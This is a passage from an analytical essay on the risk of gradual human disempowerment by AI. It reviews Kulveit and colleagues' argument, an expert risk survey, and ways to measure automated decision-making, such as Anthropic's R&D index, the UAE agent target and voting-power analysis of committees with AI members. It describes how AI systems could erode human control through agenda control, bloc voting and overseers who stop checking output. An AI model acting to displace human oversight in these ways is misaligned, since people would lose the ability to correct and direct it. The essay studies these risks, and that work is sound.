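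The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower process. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and argue that AI will take decades to spread because organisations and laws change slowly. They expect it to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. If they are right, firms will have time to notice problems and reverse course, as Klarna began to do with its customer service.

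Slow adoption is consistent with an argument about a gradual process, but it matters for the conclusion because it gives governments time to write rules, and a rule can remove the competitive disadvantage altogether. If the law makes every insurer keep its reviewers, neither insurer will lose customers by keeping them. Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind economically. They also cite Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that economic and military competition limits large-scale outcomes even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while.

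Competitive pressure is much weaker in some institutions than in others. A housing office has no rival that could take its tenants, and it can stay slow for decades without going bankrupt. A finance minister may still replace its staff with automated systems to save money, but voters can reverse that choice more easily than an insurer can ignore a cheaper competitor. The premise about competition is therefore most convincing for traded goods, finance and armed forces, and less convincing for much of local government's work.

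### Owners, voters and the spread of losses

People who lose their jobs might keep their power by owning shares in the companies that use AI, or by voting for a government that taxes those companies and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off, but they think it shifts the burden onto the state. If the state is funded by taxes on AI companies and citizens live on payments from the state, they depend on a government that no longer needs what they produce. The vote would be most people's main remaining way to influence the state, and the state would have little to lose by weakening it.

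On ownership, they cite a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge about England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning capital may therefore not be enough to keep power when technology changes fast. The example is better evidence that owners could lose influence than that they could become poor, because many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations. The aristocrats also lost power to other people, not to machines. A better-known problem with relying on ownership is that most people own few shares.

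A loss of human influence in one area could spread to others because economic, cultural and political power can each be used to gain the other two. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking. AI companies similarly have an incentive to oppose rules that would reduce their future profits. But the same connections can also help correct a problem. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted their advertising, and smoking lost much of its appeal.

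We therefore cannot predict the outcome from the connections alone. The argument also depends on Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the same incentives favour replacing people in the economy, culture and the state at once, which could leave none of them able to correct the others. That claim depends heavily on how strong competition is. If local government and courts can keep people in their roles without much disadvantage, voters can still regulate the rest through them.

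### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

In a hypothetical economy, people direct 70 of the 100 units of total spending. Thirty years later, they direct 140 units and are twice as well off, but total spending has grown to 2,000 units, most of it on computing infrastructure and machines that serve other machines. People would not notice from their own bank accounts that their share of spending had fallen from 70 per cent to 7.

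Politics could look just as healthy, with elections continuing and crime falling, while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues compare what could happen to human culture with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce elaborate traditional work and share it widely, and in some ways these cultures are livelier than ever, but they are marginal in the states that surround them. Human culture as a whole might likewise produce more and better work than before but have little influence on the direction of society.

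In Bales's terms, this would be disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen. Someone who cares only about welfare may reasonably disagree.

Absolute disempowerment could begin with rising prices. AI-run businesses need land, energy and raw materials, and if they can earn more from a field than a farmer can, they will outbid the farmer. Suppliers might also stop making goods for people whose spending is a tiny share of the total. Entertainment could then be almost free while food was hard to afford. The law might also become too complicated for anyone to follow without a machine's help.

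A falling share is not enough to turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. In the invented economy, suppose that food, housing and energy for everyone cost 20 units. People direct 140, so the price of these necessities would have to rise more than sevenfold before people as a group could no longer pay. If incomes were unequal, poorer people would run short much earlier. Somebody could also take people's property, and Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and Stiglitz on the possibility that people would be too weak to defend it. Both routes are possible, but a reader can accept the argument up to relative disempowerment and still doubt that hunger would follow.

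### Whether people could stop it

People would presumably notice at least some of this and try to stop it, perhaps with help from AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* reasonably argues that aligned AI could increase people's effective control. An honest AI adviser could warn a minister that her department can no longer check its own software. It could also help rival governments find treaty terms they would not have found alone.

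Yet an adviser can be loyal to its user and still make the common problem worse. If an insurer asks whether it can afford to keep its reviewers while its rival drops them, an honest adviser will say no. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does exactly what it was told. The two insurers need an agreement that binds them both, and advisers might help them reach one. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose better tools for bargaining and AI delegates that represent people's interests. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI improves cooperation faster than it strengthens the reasons to replace people, which alignment alone doesn't settle.

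The problem could be hard to notice, because people usually judge how well a country is run by its economic growth and low crime. Officials who want to check a complicated AI system may also need another AI system to help them. Revolt has been the last resort, and governments have feared it partly because soldiers can refuse to shoot. Automated surveillance and policing could make revolt less of a threat, and dependence on the systems could make the delegation hard to reverse.

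Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, although they believe people can still intervene. They describe ways disempowerment could become permanent but do not show that it probably would. Their argument may be enough to justify serious work on a risk this large, but it does not give governments a probability to use in planning.

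### What a panel of experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to quantify 24 AI risks with a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and other organisations. The study ran three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

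One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. It says people could feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled". The researchers asked experts to rate only the risks they knew about, and 127 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in this one.

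Each expert considered two scenarios for the five years to September 2030 and, for each one, spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than 100 billion dollars or caused a global collapse of democracy.

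With pragmatic mitigations, the panel's average probability of catastrophe from loss of human agency was between 5 and 10 per cent. All 24 risks were above 5 per cent, and five remained above 10 per cent. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but loss of agency was not among the five most severe.

The panel also rated risks that correspond roughly to parts of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It put the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states, at 16.6 per cent under business as usual and 7 per cent with mitigations. For the centralisation of power and wealth, its estimates were 18 per cent and 11 per cent. The panel therefore seems to have expected mitigations to reduce the risk from racing more than the risk from concentrated power. Multiplying these figures would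 not give a probability for the whole argument, because the risks overlap and the panel did not estimate how likely they were to occur together.

The range of 5 to 10 per cent is a poor estimate of gradual disempowerment in particular. It covers only the years to 2030, and the severity scale has no category for lost influence itself, so an expert could count it only as another harm, such as damage to rights or democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may make security threats easier to imagine than gradual social and economic shifts.

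The experts also considered very different harms. One put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent under business as usual and 5 per cent with mitigations, and mentioned gradual disempowerment as a reason. Another worried about suicides among people who depend on chatbots for emotional support. A third feared that society would come to rely so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that it could not switch them off to find the fault if they collectively behaved in ways nobody intended. An average of these answers therefore combines a mental-health problem with the loss of society's ability to govern itself.

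Several features of the study probably push the estimates up. Of 826 people invited by the team or through colleagues' nominations, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered, so people already worried about AI may be over-represented. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The financial threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low. One participant pointed out that it would be met if a million software engineers each lost a year's salary of $100,000, even if the future turned out well.

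MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that presents the study, says that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. It also suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough when the risk comes from competition or the replacement of human labour, and mentions competition policy and labour protections as additional measures. The study's authors and Kulveit and colleagues largely agree on this point, but the panel's numbers are not a test of whether they are right.

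### Which premises measurement can test

The replacement of people is the easiest premise to check. Statisticians already track labour's share of national income, and Kulveit and colleagues propose further indicators for the economy, culture and politics. A stable share would not be very reassuring, though, because in their model human work holds its value and then loses it abruptly. It would be more useful to know which tasks still need a person and whether their number is falling.

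Researchers could test the competition premise by comparing similar firms that kept human review with firms that dropped it. If the firms with reviewers lost customers or closed more often, that would support the premise. Researchers could also count how often organisations bring people back after automating. Frequent, cheap reversals would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while reversals that became rarer as software improved would support that of Kulveit and colleagues.

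History offers some evidence on whether institutions serve people because they need them. Researchers can compare countries before and after they discovered oil, or armies that relied on mass conscription with armies that did not. Such comparisons are difficult because oil and war also change many other things. No state has ever managed without human labour, so any conclusion about a state that did would go beyond the evidence.

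Researchers can only partly test whether losses in one area spread to another. They could examine whether industries that automate quickly also gain influence over the laws that govern them, but a positive result would be ambiguous, since industries with political influence may also find it easier to automate. Nobody can directly observe whether the losses are permanent, but researchers can study how hard it is to take back particular decisions.

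Even good data would need interpretation, because more automation does not necessarily mean less human control. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful support from harmful displacement as one of the open research questions.

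## Counting the decisions that automated systems make

A count of automated decisions cannot show by itself how much control people have kept, but it is the natural place to start. The simplest indicator is the share of decisions that automated systems make:

S = (sum of the weights of automated decisions) / (sum of the weights of all decisions)

A decision's weight is how much it counts in the total. If every weight is 1, S is an ordinary percentage of decisions. With unequal weights, a decision about a national budget can count for more than one about a parking permit. Anyone using the formula first has to choose what counts as one decision, how much it weighs and when it counts as automated. Depending on those choices, S can range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

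### One agency, several answers

A hypothetical grants agency shows how far apart the answers can be. In one year, its software renews 96,000 small grants without human review, its staff make 3,900 larger awards, and its senior officials make 100 very large decisions.

| Who decides | Decisions | Euros each | Total in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 96,000 | 200 | 19.2 million |
| Staff | 3,900 | 5,000 | 19.5 million |
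| Senior officials | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 million |

The automated share is 96 per cent by number and about 14 per cent by money (19.2 million out of 138.7 million). One could also object that the software applied one rule 96,000 times rather than making 96,000 decisions. If the renewals count as a single decision to adopt a rule, the agency made 4,001 decisions that year and the automated share is about 0.02 per cent. The share falls to zero if a committee of officials adopted the rule, because people then made that decision too.

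All of these figures are arithmetically correct, so a minister can announce 96 per cent to look modern or 0.02 to calm a nervous parliament. Which figure is useful depends on the purpose. The count by number reflects the experience of grant holders, most of whom got their decision from a machine. An auditor who wants to know who controls the budget would measure by money instead.

Treating the renewals as one decision makes sense if officials wrote the rule, for example "renew if income is still below the limit". It makes less sense if the software learned from past renewals which grants to renew. In that case, the officials chose a goal and some data, but they never adopted the rule that the software follows, and that rule might surprise them.

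Weighting by money prevents anyone from changing the result by splitting or merging decisions. The renewals come to 19.2 million euros whether they count as one decision or as 96,000. But if the weight is the money paid out, a program that refused every tenant's housing claim would have no weight. The amount claimed would be a better weight there. Custody rulings and changes to the voting age have no price, but they could be weighted by the number of people affected or by how hard they are to reverse. Somebody would then have to decide how many parking permits count as much as one custody ruling. It seems more honest to publish S with several sets of weights than to look for a single correct set.

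If the agency's software also drafted the 3,900 staff awards and staff approved them unchanged, those awards would be at level 5 on the ten-step scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used, where software acts once a person approves. Counting level 5 as automated would raise the automated share from 96 to 99.9 per cent by number and from 14 to 28 per cent by money. The choice matters because so much official work is done this way, and a count cannot show whether staff checked the drafts carefully before approving them. That needs a separate test, such as planting errors to see whether staff catch them.

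S can also rise when people have not handed over any decisions. If the agency has its software check all 96,000 small grants for fraud every night, it adds about 35 million automated decisions a year, and the share by number rises to almost 100 per cent. The staff still make the same 3,900 awards, so delegation has not increased. Statisticians handle a similar problem with inflation by following the price of a fixed basket of goods. One could list the decisions that people made in a base year and track what happens to them. The list would become outdated, as baskets do, but it would at least measure how far automated systems had replaced people in making those decisions.

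### The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose

A single figure for the share of decisions that automated systems make also leaves out most of what worries people about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics, and for how power in one area turns into power in another. They concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. The amount of available data also varies widely.

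| Proposed indicator | Do data exist? |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | Yes, in national accounts |
| AI's share of output, separate from labour and capital | Not as a standard series; national accounts treat software and computers as capital |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Apparently no public series |
| Spending by AI without supervision | Apparently no public series |
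| Wealth of AI-heavy industries compared with human-centred ones | Partly; figures by industry exist, but someone has to sort the industries |
| Share of widely consumed content that people or AI mainly created | Estimates only, which often rely on fallible detection software |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Surveys of use exist; depth is harder to measure |
| AI's ability to move people, persuade them or invent ideologies | Experiments on persuasion exist, with much less on ideologies |
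| Complexity of legislation | Yes; anyone can calculate it from published laws |
| AI's role in courts, policy-making and security | Partly, through public registers; security is mostly secret |
| Influence of democratic procedures on outcomes | Partly; political scientists compare public opinion with policy, and disagree about the results |
| AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation | Lobbying registers show clients and spending, but generally not the software |

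The best data measure quantities that are only indirectly related to actual decisions. For example, labour's share of output can stay flat while software takes over decisions about what to produce. The complexity of legislation is meant as a proxy for whether people can still understand the law, but tax codes were already unreadable when lawyers wrote them without AI. Good AI assistants may also help people understand long statutes better than earlier generations understood short ones.

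The share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI measures the risk much more directly, and it is probably the most useful figure to have. Companies don't collect it in any form that outsiders can see. Board minutes record that the directors approved a factory, and perhaps who voted against it, but they seldom record that all three sites on the shortlist came from a program. Measuring this share would first require companies to record where their options come from.

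Spending without supervision is hard to define as well as hard to find. When a purchasing program buys 10,000 euros' worth of computing time on its own, the purchase is clearly unsupervised if no manager approved a budget, but less clearly so if one approved 50,000 euros a month. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website devoted to gradual disempowerment, aims to gather indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society in one place. Such a collection is useful, but it cannot include the missing corporate figures until somebody records them.

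### Registers, trades and surveys

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. American federal agencies list their uses of AI in inventories, the Netherlands has a public algorithm register, and British departments publish records of algorithmic tools. An entry normally describes a system and its purpose but not how many cases it handles, and nobody can calculate S without that number. A program that summarises emails can therefore have as long an entry as one that scores benefit claims for fraud. Registers also tend to leave out defence and intelligence. They do help people find where programs are used, which is valuable to a tenant who suspects that a program contributed to the decision to refuse her.

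Automated decisions look much easier to count in stock markets, because every trade has a size, a price and a time. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote that estimates typically put high-frequency trading at half of American share volume or more. The figure is old, and it covers only the fastest firms, which may buy and sell the same share within seconds and so contribute a lot of volume. Other automated trading is slower. When a pension fund's managers decide to sell a million shares, for example, software may carry out that one human decision as thousands of small automated trades, so as not to push the price down.

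Under EU rules that took effect in 2018, investment firms report to their regulator which person or algorithm made an investment decision and, in a separate field, which person or algorithm executed it. Few other industries record anything like this. The reports are confidential, but other public bodies, such as a housing ministry, could also ask separately who made a decision and who carried it out.

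Business surveys generally count the firms that use AI. The US Census Bureau and the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, both ask companies whether they use it. A bakery that makes its posters with an image generator can answer yes, and so can a bank whose software approves loans. The surveys are therefore a reasonable guide to how widely the technology has spread, but a poor guide to how many decisions those firms have automated. Once nearly every firm answers yes, the figure can hardly rise, even if firms go on to automate much more.

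The AI company Anthropic has tried to get closer to a count by studying how people use its model, Claude. *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company classed 57 per cent of use as augmentation, in which AI works with a person, and 43 per cent as automation, in which it does the task directly. In early 2026 Anthropic still put augmentation at just over half of conversations on its own website, while automated use dominated where other companies had connected Claude to their software. One would expect this gap, since people open a chat window to talk. The overall balance therefore depends on how one weighs conversations against business traffic. Many conversations also involve no collective decision, such as a request for a poem about a cat.

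### How much of its own research Anthropic has automated

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the non-profit research group Epoch AI. O\*NET is an American database of about 1,000 jobs and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. Epoch AI wanted a more detailed version for AI research, so it divided the work into more than sixty tasks and rated each one from 0 to 5.

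| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1, marginal | Occasional help, such as looking something up |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
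| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work is at the level of collaboration or above, and none of it is fully autonomous. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the earlier figure at 1 per cent in March, which would make the rise slightly faster.

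The automated share of the same work in the same month is therefore over 90 per cent, 26 per cent or zero, depending on the level at which counting starts. Level 3 is a poor starting point for counting automated decisions, because by definition a person still makes the decisions at that level. Level 4 is more interesting because the person keeps formal authority by approving the result. But after making a general request and leaving the machine to do a long stretch of work, she may have little influence over what the result contains.

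The exact figure may not be reliable, because Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk. The models might rate Claude too highly, but a moderate bias probably would not explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in half a year, so the direction of the trend is more believable than its level.

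Epoch AI had already called its own ratings "quite subjective". Its researchers split a task in two if they thought AI would automate the parts at very different times, and they acknowledge that the tasks could be divided more finely or more coarsely. The grants agency has the same problem with counting renewals. The researchers also warn that a list of what human researchers do could be irrelevant if AI systems do research in some other way. For example, a team of programs might not need the memos that a human team writes to keep its members informed.

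Anthropic has released enough other figures to show what different units do to the answer.

| Measure at Anthropic in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions by AI agents in research and engineering, August | More than 1 billion |
| Working hours of interactive agents and of employees, August | 6 to 1 |
| Contributions to the company's code written by Claude, September | More than 90 per cent |
| Value of internal Claude use compared with personnel costs | Higher, for the first time in April |
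| Research and development that Claude leads, August | 26 per cent |
| Research and development that is fully autonomous, August | None |

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of steps with software tools. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company's employees could not have made a billion research decisions in a month, and would not have been asked to. The automated share of decisions, measured by number, would therefore be virtually 100 per cent, and about as uninformative as a count of the nightly fraud checks.

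The ratio of hours comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) and would give a share of 86 per cent. But as iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out, the hours are time spent on computing and using tools, which does not prove that the work was useful. A faster chip would reduce the agents' hours without returning any decisions to humans.

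The comparison with personnel costs has a similar weakness. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, takes it from the company's filing for its stock market listing, which values internal use at the prices customers pay and leaves the shares that employees receive as pay out of personnel costs. If Anthropic halved its prices, the value of its internal use would fall by half even if nobody changed how they worked. This figure, too, measures spending on AI, so it can't substitute for a measure of spending by AI, which is what Kulveit and colleagues wanted.

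The percentage of code written by AI is the most solid of these measurements because one can count contributions, but writing code is mostly the last of the four stages of a decision, carrying it out. Epoch AI suggests sorting a company's records of AI use into categories such as writing the code for an experiment and deciding which experiment to run next, and the second category is the one that matters here. Judged by the percentage of code, a company where Claude writes all the code would look far more automated than one where Claude chooses the experiments and people write the code, even if people choose every experiment at the first company.

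METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has provided a limited outside check. It worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that the company's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. That is roughly consistent with an index in which Claude leads a quarter of the work. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would like. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public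 evidence on this subject as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Anthropic has released more than most, but outsiders still can't recalculate the 26 per cent.

### A government that wants a higher share

The United Arab Emirates has set a target for a share of this kind. In April 2026 its government announced that it would move half of government sectors and services to AI agents within two years. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the country's prime minister says the AI is "for autonomous execution and decision-making", which, taken literally, is level 7 or higher on the ten-step scale. He also calls AI a partner that will "support decisions", which might be level 4.

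It is less clear what the half is a share of. The April announcement refers to sectors, services and operations, while Dubai Media Office's later *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* gives the goal as "at least 50 per cent of the federal services and operations". Neither contains a formula, a unit of count or a test for when a service has been converted.

The choice of unit could make a large difference. Suppose a ministry has ten services. Visa renewal handles 900,000 requests a year, and the other nine handle 1,000 each. If the ministry converts five of the small services, it has reached 50 per cent of services but only about half of one per cent of requests. If it converts only visa renewal, it has reached 10 per cent of services and 99 per cent of requests. In the second case it falls far short of the target, although almost everyone who uses its services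 now deals with an agent.

Dubai Media Office lists four first agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support. They give some idea of what could count as a converted operation. A list of such operations would count each agent once, even though a tax auditing agent might influence which firms are inspected, while a technical support agent presumably deals mostly with password problems.

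The way the government enforces the target makes a generous count more likely. It will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the new systems. In each ministry or agency, a team headed by the minister or chief sets the targets and the indicators for measuring progress. The people being assessed therefore have a large say in how they are measured, and some will probably count borderline services as agentic. A reported 50 per cent in 2028 could reflect either a real transfer of decisions or the widespread use of chatbots.

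The announcements also include promises of faster and cheaper services and training for 80,000 federal employees, so officials may keep a large role, and many residents will be glad to get a permit in minutes. A rising share is the aim of this policy, but researchers who study gradual disempowerment would see it as a reason to look closer. The share doesn't show who is right, because it doesn't measure whether Emirati officials and residents end up with more say or less.

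### When adoption makes people stronger

David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, makes this objection in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. He argues that many of the measurements proposed in his own field do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Everybody could have AI write all of their code without anybody losing power in an important sense. Many people will see such heavy use as good news, because AI is doing so much valuable work for them.

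This is a serious problem for S that no choice of weights can fix. Suppose two mayors run cities that automate 80 per cent of their spending decisions. The first sets the priorities, gets a plan in an hour instead of a month, and sends it back until it does what she wants. The second signs a finished budget that she can't understand. If both cities count decisions in the same way, they have the same S under any set of weights.

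Krueger suggests several supplements, including a formal definition of power borrowed from AI research. There, power means roughly how well someone could do on average across many different goals. Suppose the law allows a housing officer five outcomes for a claim, each right for a different kind of tenant, and all five kinds are equally common. If she can choose any outcome, she can do the right thing every time, so her power is 1. If a program shows her only two of the five, she can do the right thing for only two kinds of tenant, and her power falls to 0.4. She still signs every decision, so a count that leaves out software's short lists would record no automation.

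The formula assumes that people make the best possible use of their options, so it can overestimate their power. Krueger gives the example of a remote control for the whole universe with unlabelled buttons. The formula would give the remote's owner enormous power because she could in theory do anything, but in practice she can't do much with it. An officer who sees five outcomes on her screen but doesn't know what they lead to is in a similar position. Krueger therefore also proposes asking how well people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has power over her tools, whereas someone who types prompts into an image generator and keeps the best result is closer to a curator.

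Another method is to ask people whether they feel disempowered. This is easy to do, and people know more about their own working day than anyone else does. But self-reports about AI can differ widely from other measurements. In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees thought that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast, according to Diario Popular, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress had roughly doubled. The first figure is about individual speed and the second is about the whole company's progress, but the gap is large enough to justify caution with surveys. People who have slowly stopped checking a system's work may also still feel in charge. To detect this, Krueger suggests sending overseers examples that they ought to flag.

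His most practical suggestion is to combine adoption figures with social science, such as interviews with the people who use AI in a given sector. Wilmers and colleagues did something like this in their study of Anthropic's workforce, using staffing and usage data, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. They found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many had turned to what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools to see what the agents are doing. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that such work grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, and that agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person.

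An agent that spends most of its time waiting for instructions still depends on somebody to give them, which supports the optimists' view. But nobody can spend half of every week reading, so people presumably use much of what the agents write without reading it. The same employee can both give the instructions and leave the output unread, and the ratio of six agent hours to one human hour doesn't measure either behaviour.

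## Measuring who can settle an outcome

An employee who instructs a group of agents may decide a lot or very little, depending on whether anything important could happen without her agreement. Moon and Boudreaux model this kind of dependence using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision, and treat AI systems as possible members of the group. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who settle the outcome if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

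The model has three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Moon and Boudreaux argue that these metrics suit very different kinds of institution and could reveal when the loss of human influence speeds up.

### A committee with five seats

Suppose a town has a five-member committee that awards building contracts by majority vote. Any three members who agree can settle the outcome, and a fourth or fifth supporter doesn't change it. The minimal decisive coalitions are therefore the 10 possible groups of three. If all five members are human, all 10 coalitions are entirely human.

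Now the town gives two of the seats to AI systems. Only one of the 10 coalitions is all human, because three humans remain. Six coalitions contain two humans and one AI system, and three contain one human and both systems. Every coalition includes at least one human, so the systems can't decide anything by themselves. But the humans can win without the systems only if all three agree.

With a third AI seat, one of the coalitions able to award a contract consists entirely of AI systems, and none consists entirely of humans. The two remaining humans also can't block a contract that all three systems support.

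When a third seat passes from a human to AI, the average human share of a minimal coalition falls from 60 to 40 per cent, matching the fall in the human share of seats. The average does not show that the humans have also lost their veto. It is more useful to ask whether any coalition can win without AI, and whether any can win without people.

Towns are unlikely to give software a formal vote soon. But if a councillor always votes as her program recommends, her seat is an AI seat for most practical purposes.

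### Three routes to less human influence

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the groups that can settle an outcome. In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

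| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All human | No humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three humans, after the town abolishes two seats | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three humans and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two humans and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Five humans, with two AI systems added | 35 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Five humans, with software choosing their options | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

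If the town abolishes two seats because software now does the preparatory work, two people can settle what used to take three. Every coalition is still all human, so the change appears in the size of the coalitions but not in their composition.

Adding two AI systems to the original committee of five humans takes away nobody's seat, but it raises the majority from three votes to four. Four of the five humans must now agree to win without AI support, instead of three. The number of minimal coalitions also rises from 10 to 35, but this doesn't mean that anyone has become more powerful, because larger committees have more possible majorities.

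Agenda control leaves every figure in the table as it was.

### AI members that vote together

These counts treat the members as independent, although two AI systems may run on the same model. The Banzhaf index can show how much this affects each member's power. For each member, it counts the combinations of the other members' votes for which that member's vote changes the result. Dividing that count by the sum of all members' counts gives the member's normalised share of power.

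For each of five independent members, the other four can vote in 16 ways. The member's vote changes the result only if exactly two of those four vote yes, which happens in six of the 16 cases. This number is the same for every member, so each has 20 per cent of the power and two AI systems together have 40 per cent.

If the two AI systems always vote alike, they act as one member with two votes. The three humans can vote in eight ways. In six of these, one or two humans vote yes and the AI pair decides the result. If no human votes yes, the pair's two votes are not enough to pass the motion, and if all three do, it passes whatever the pair does.

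Each human's vote now matters only when the others supply exactly two yes votes. That can happen in two ways: the AI pair votes yes and both other humans vote no, or the reverse. The shares are therefore:

AI pair: 6 / (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 50 per cent

Each human: 2 / 12 = about 17 per cent

The pair of AI systems holds 40 per cent of the seats but half of the power, although neither system has gained a vote. If three AI systems always vote alike, they hold 60 per cent of the seats and all of the power. The two humans could then attend, argue and vote without affecting any contract.

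The same arithmetic gives all the power to three councillors who always follow their party, and towns have long tolerated that. But everyone knows which party the councillors belong to, whereas a town may not know that products from two sellers run on the same model.

The index also assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely, which is not even close to true of any real committee. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, cautioned that analysing the power given by the rules is useful for predicting behaviour but not sufficient by itself. Finding out whether AI members would form a bloc requires observing how they behave.

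### How often language models share mistakes

Two competent members will often agree because they are both right, so cases in which both are wrong are more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines such cases in two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In the other set, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice.

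Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A town that buys from two sellers to get independent opinions may therefore get nearly the same opinion from both.

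Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs. Each firm picked a language model at random, ranked the applicants with it and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, around 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent, would have got none. Random ranking is an odd standard, though, because 20 good recruiters would also agree that some applicants can't do the job.

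Later studies express shared errors as an effective number of independent votes. If n voters have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

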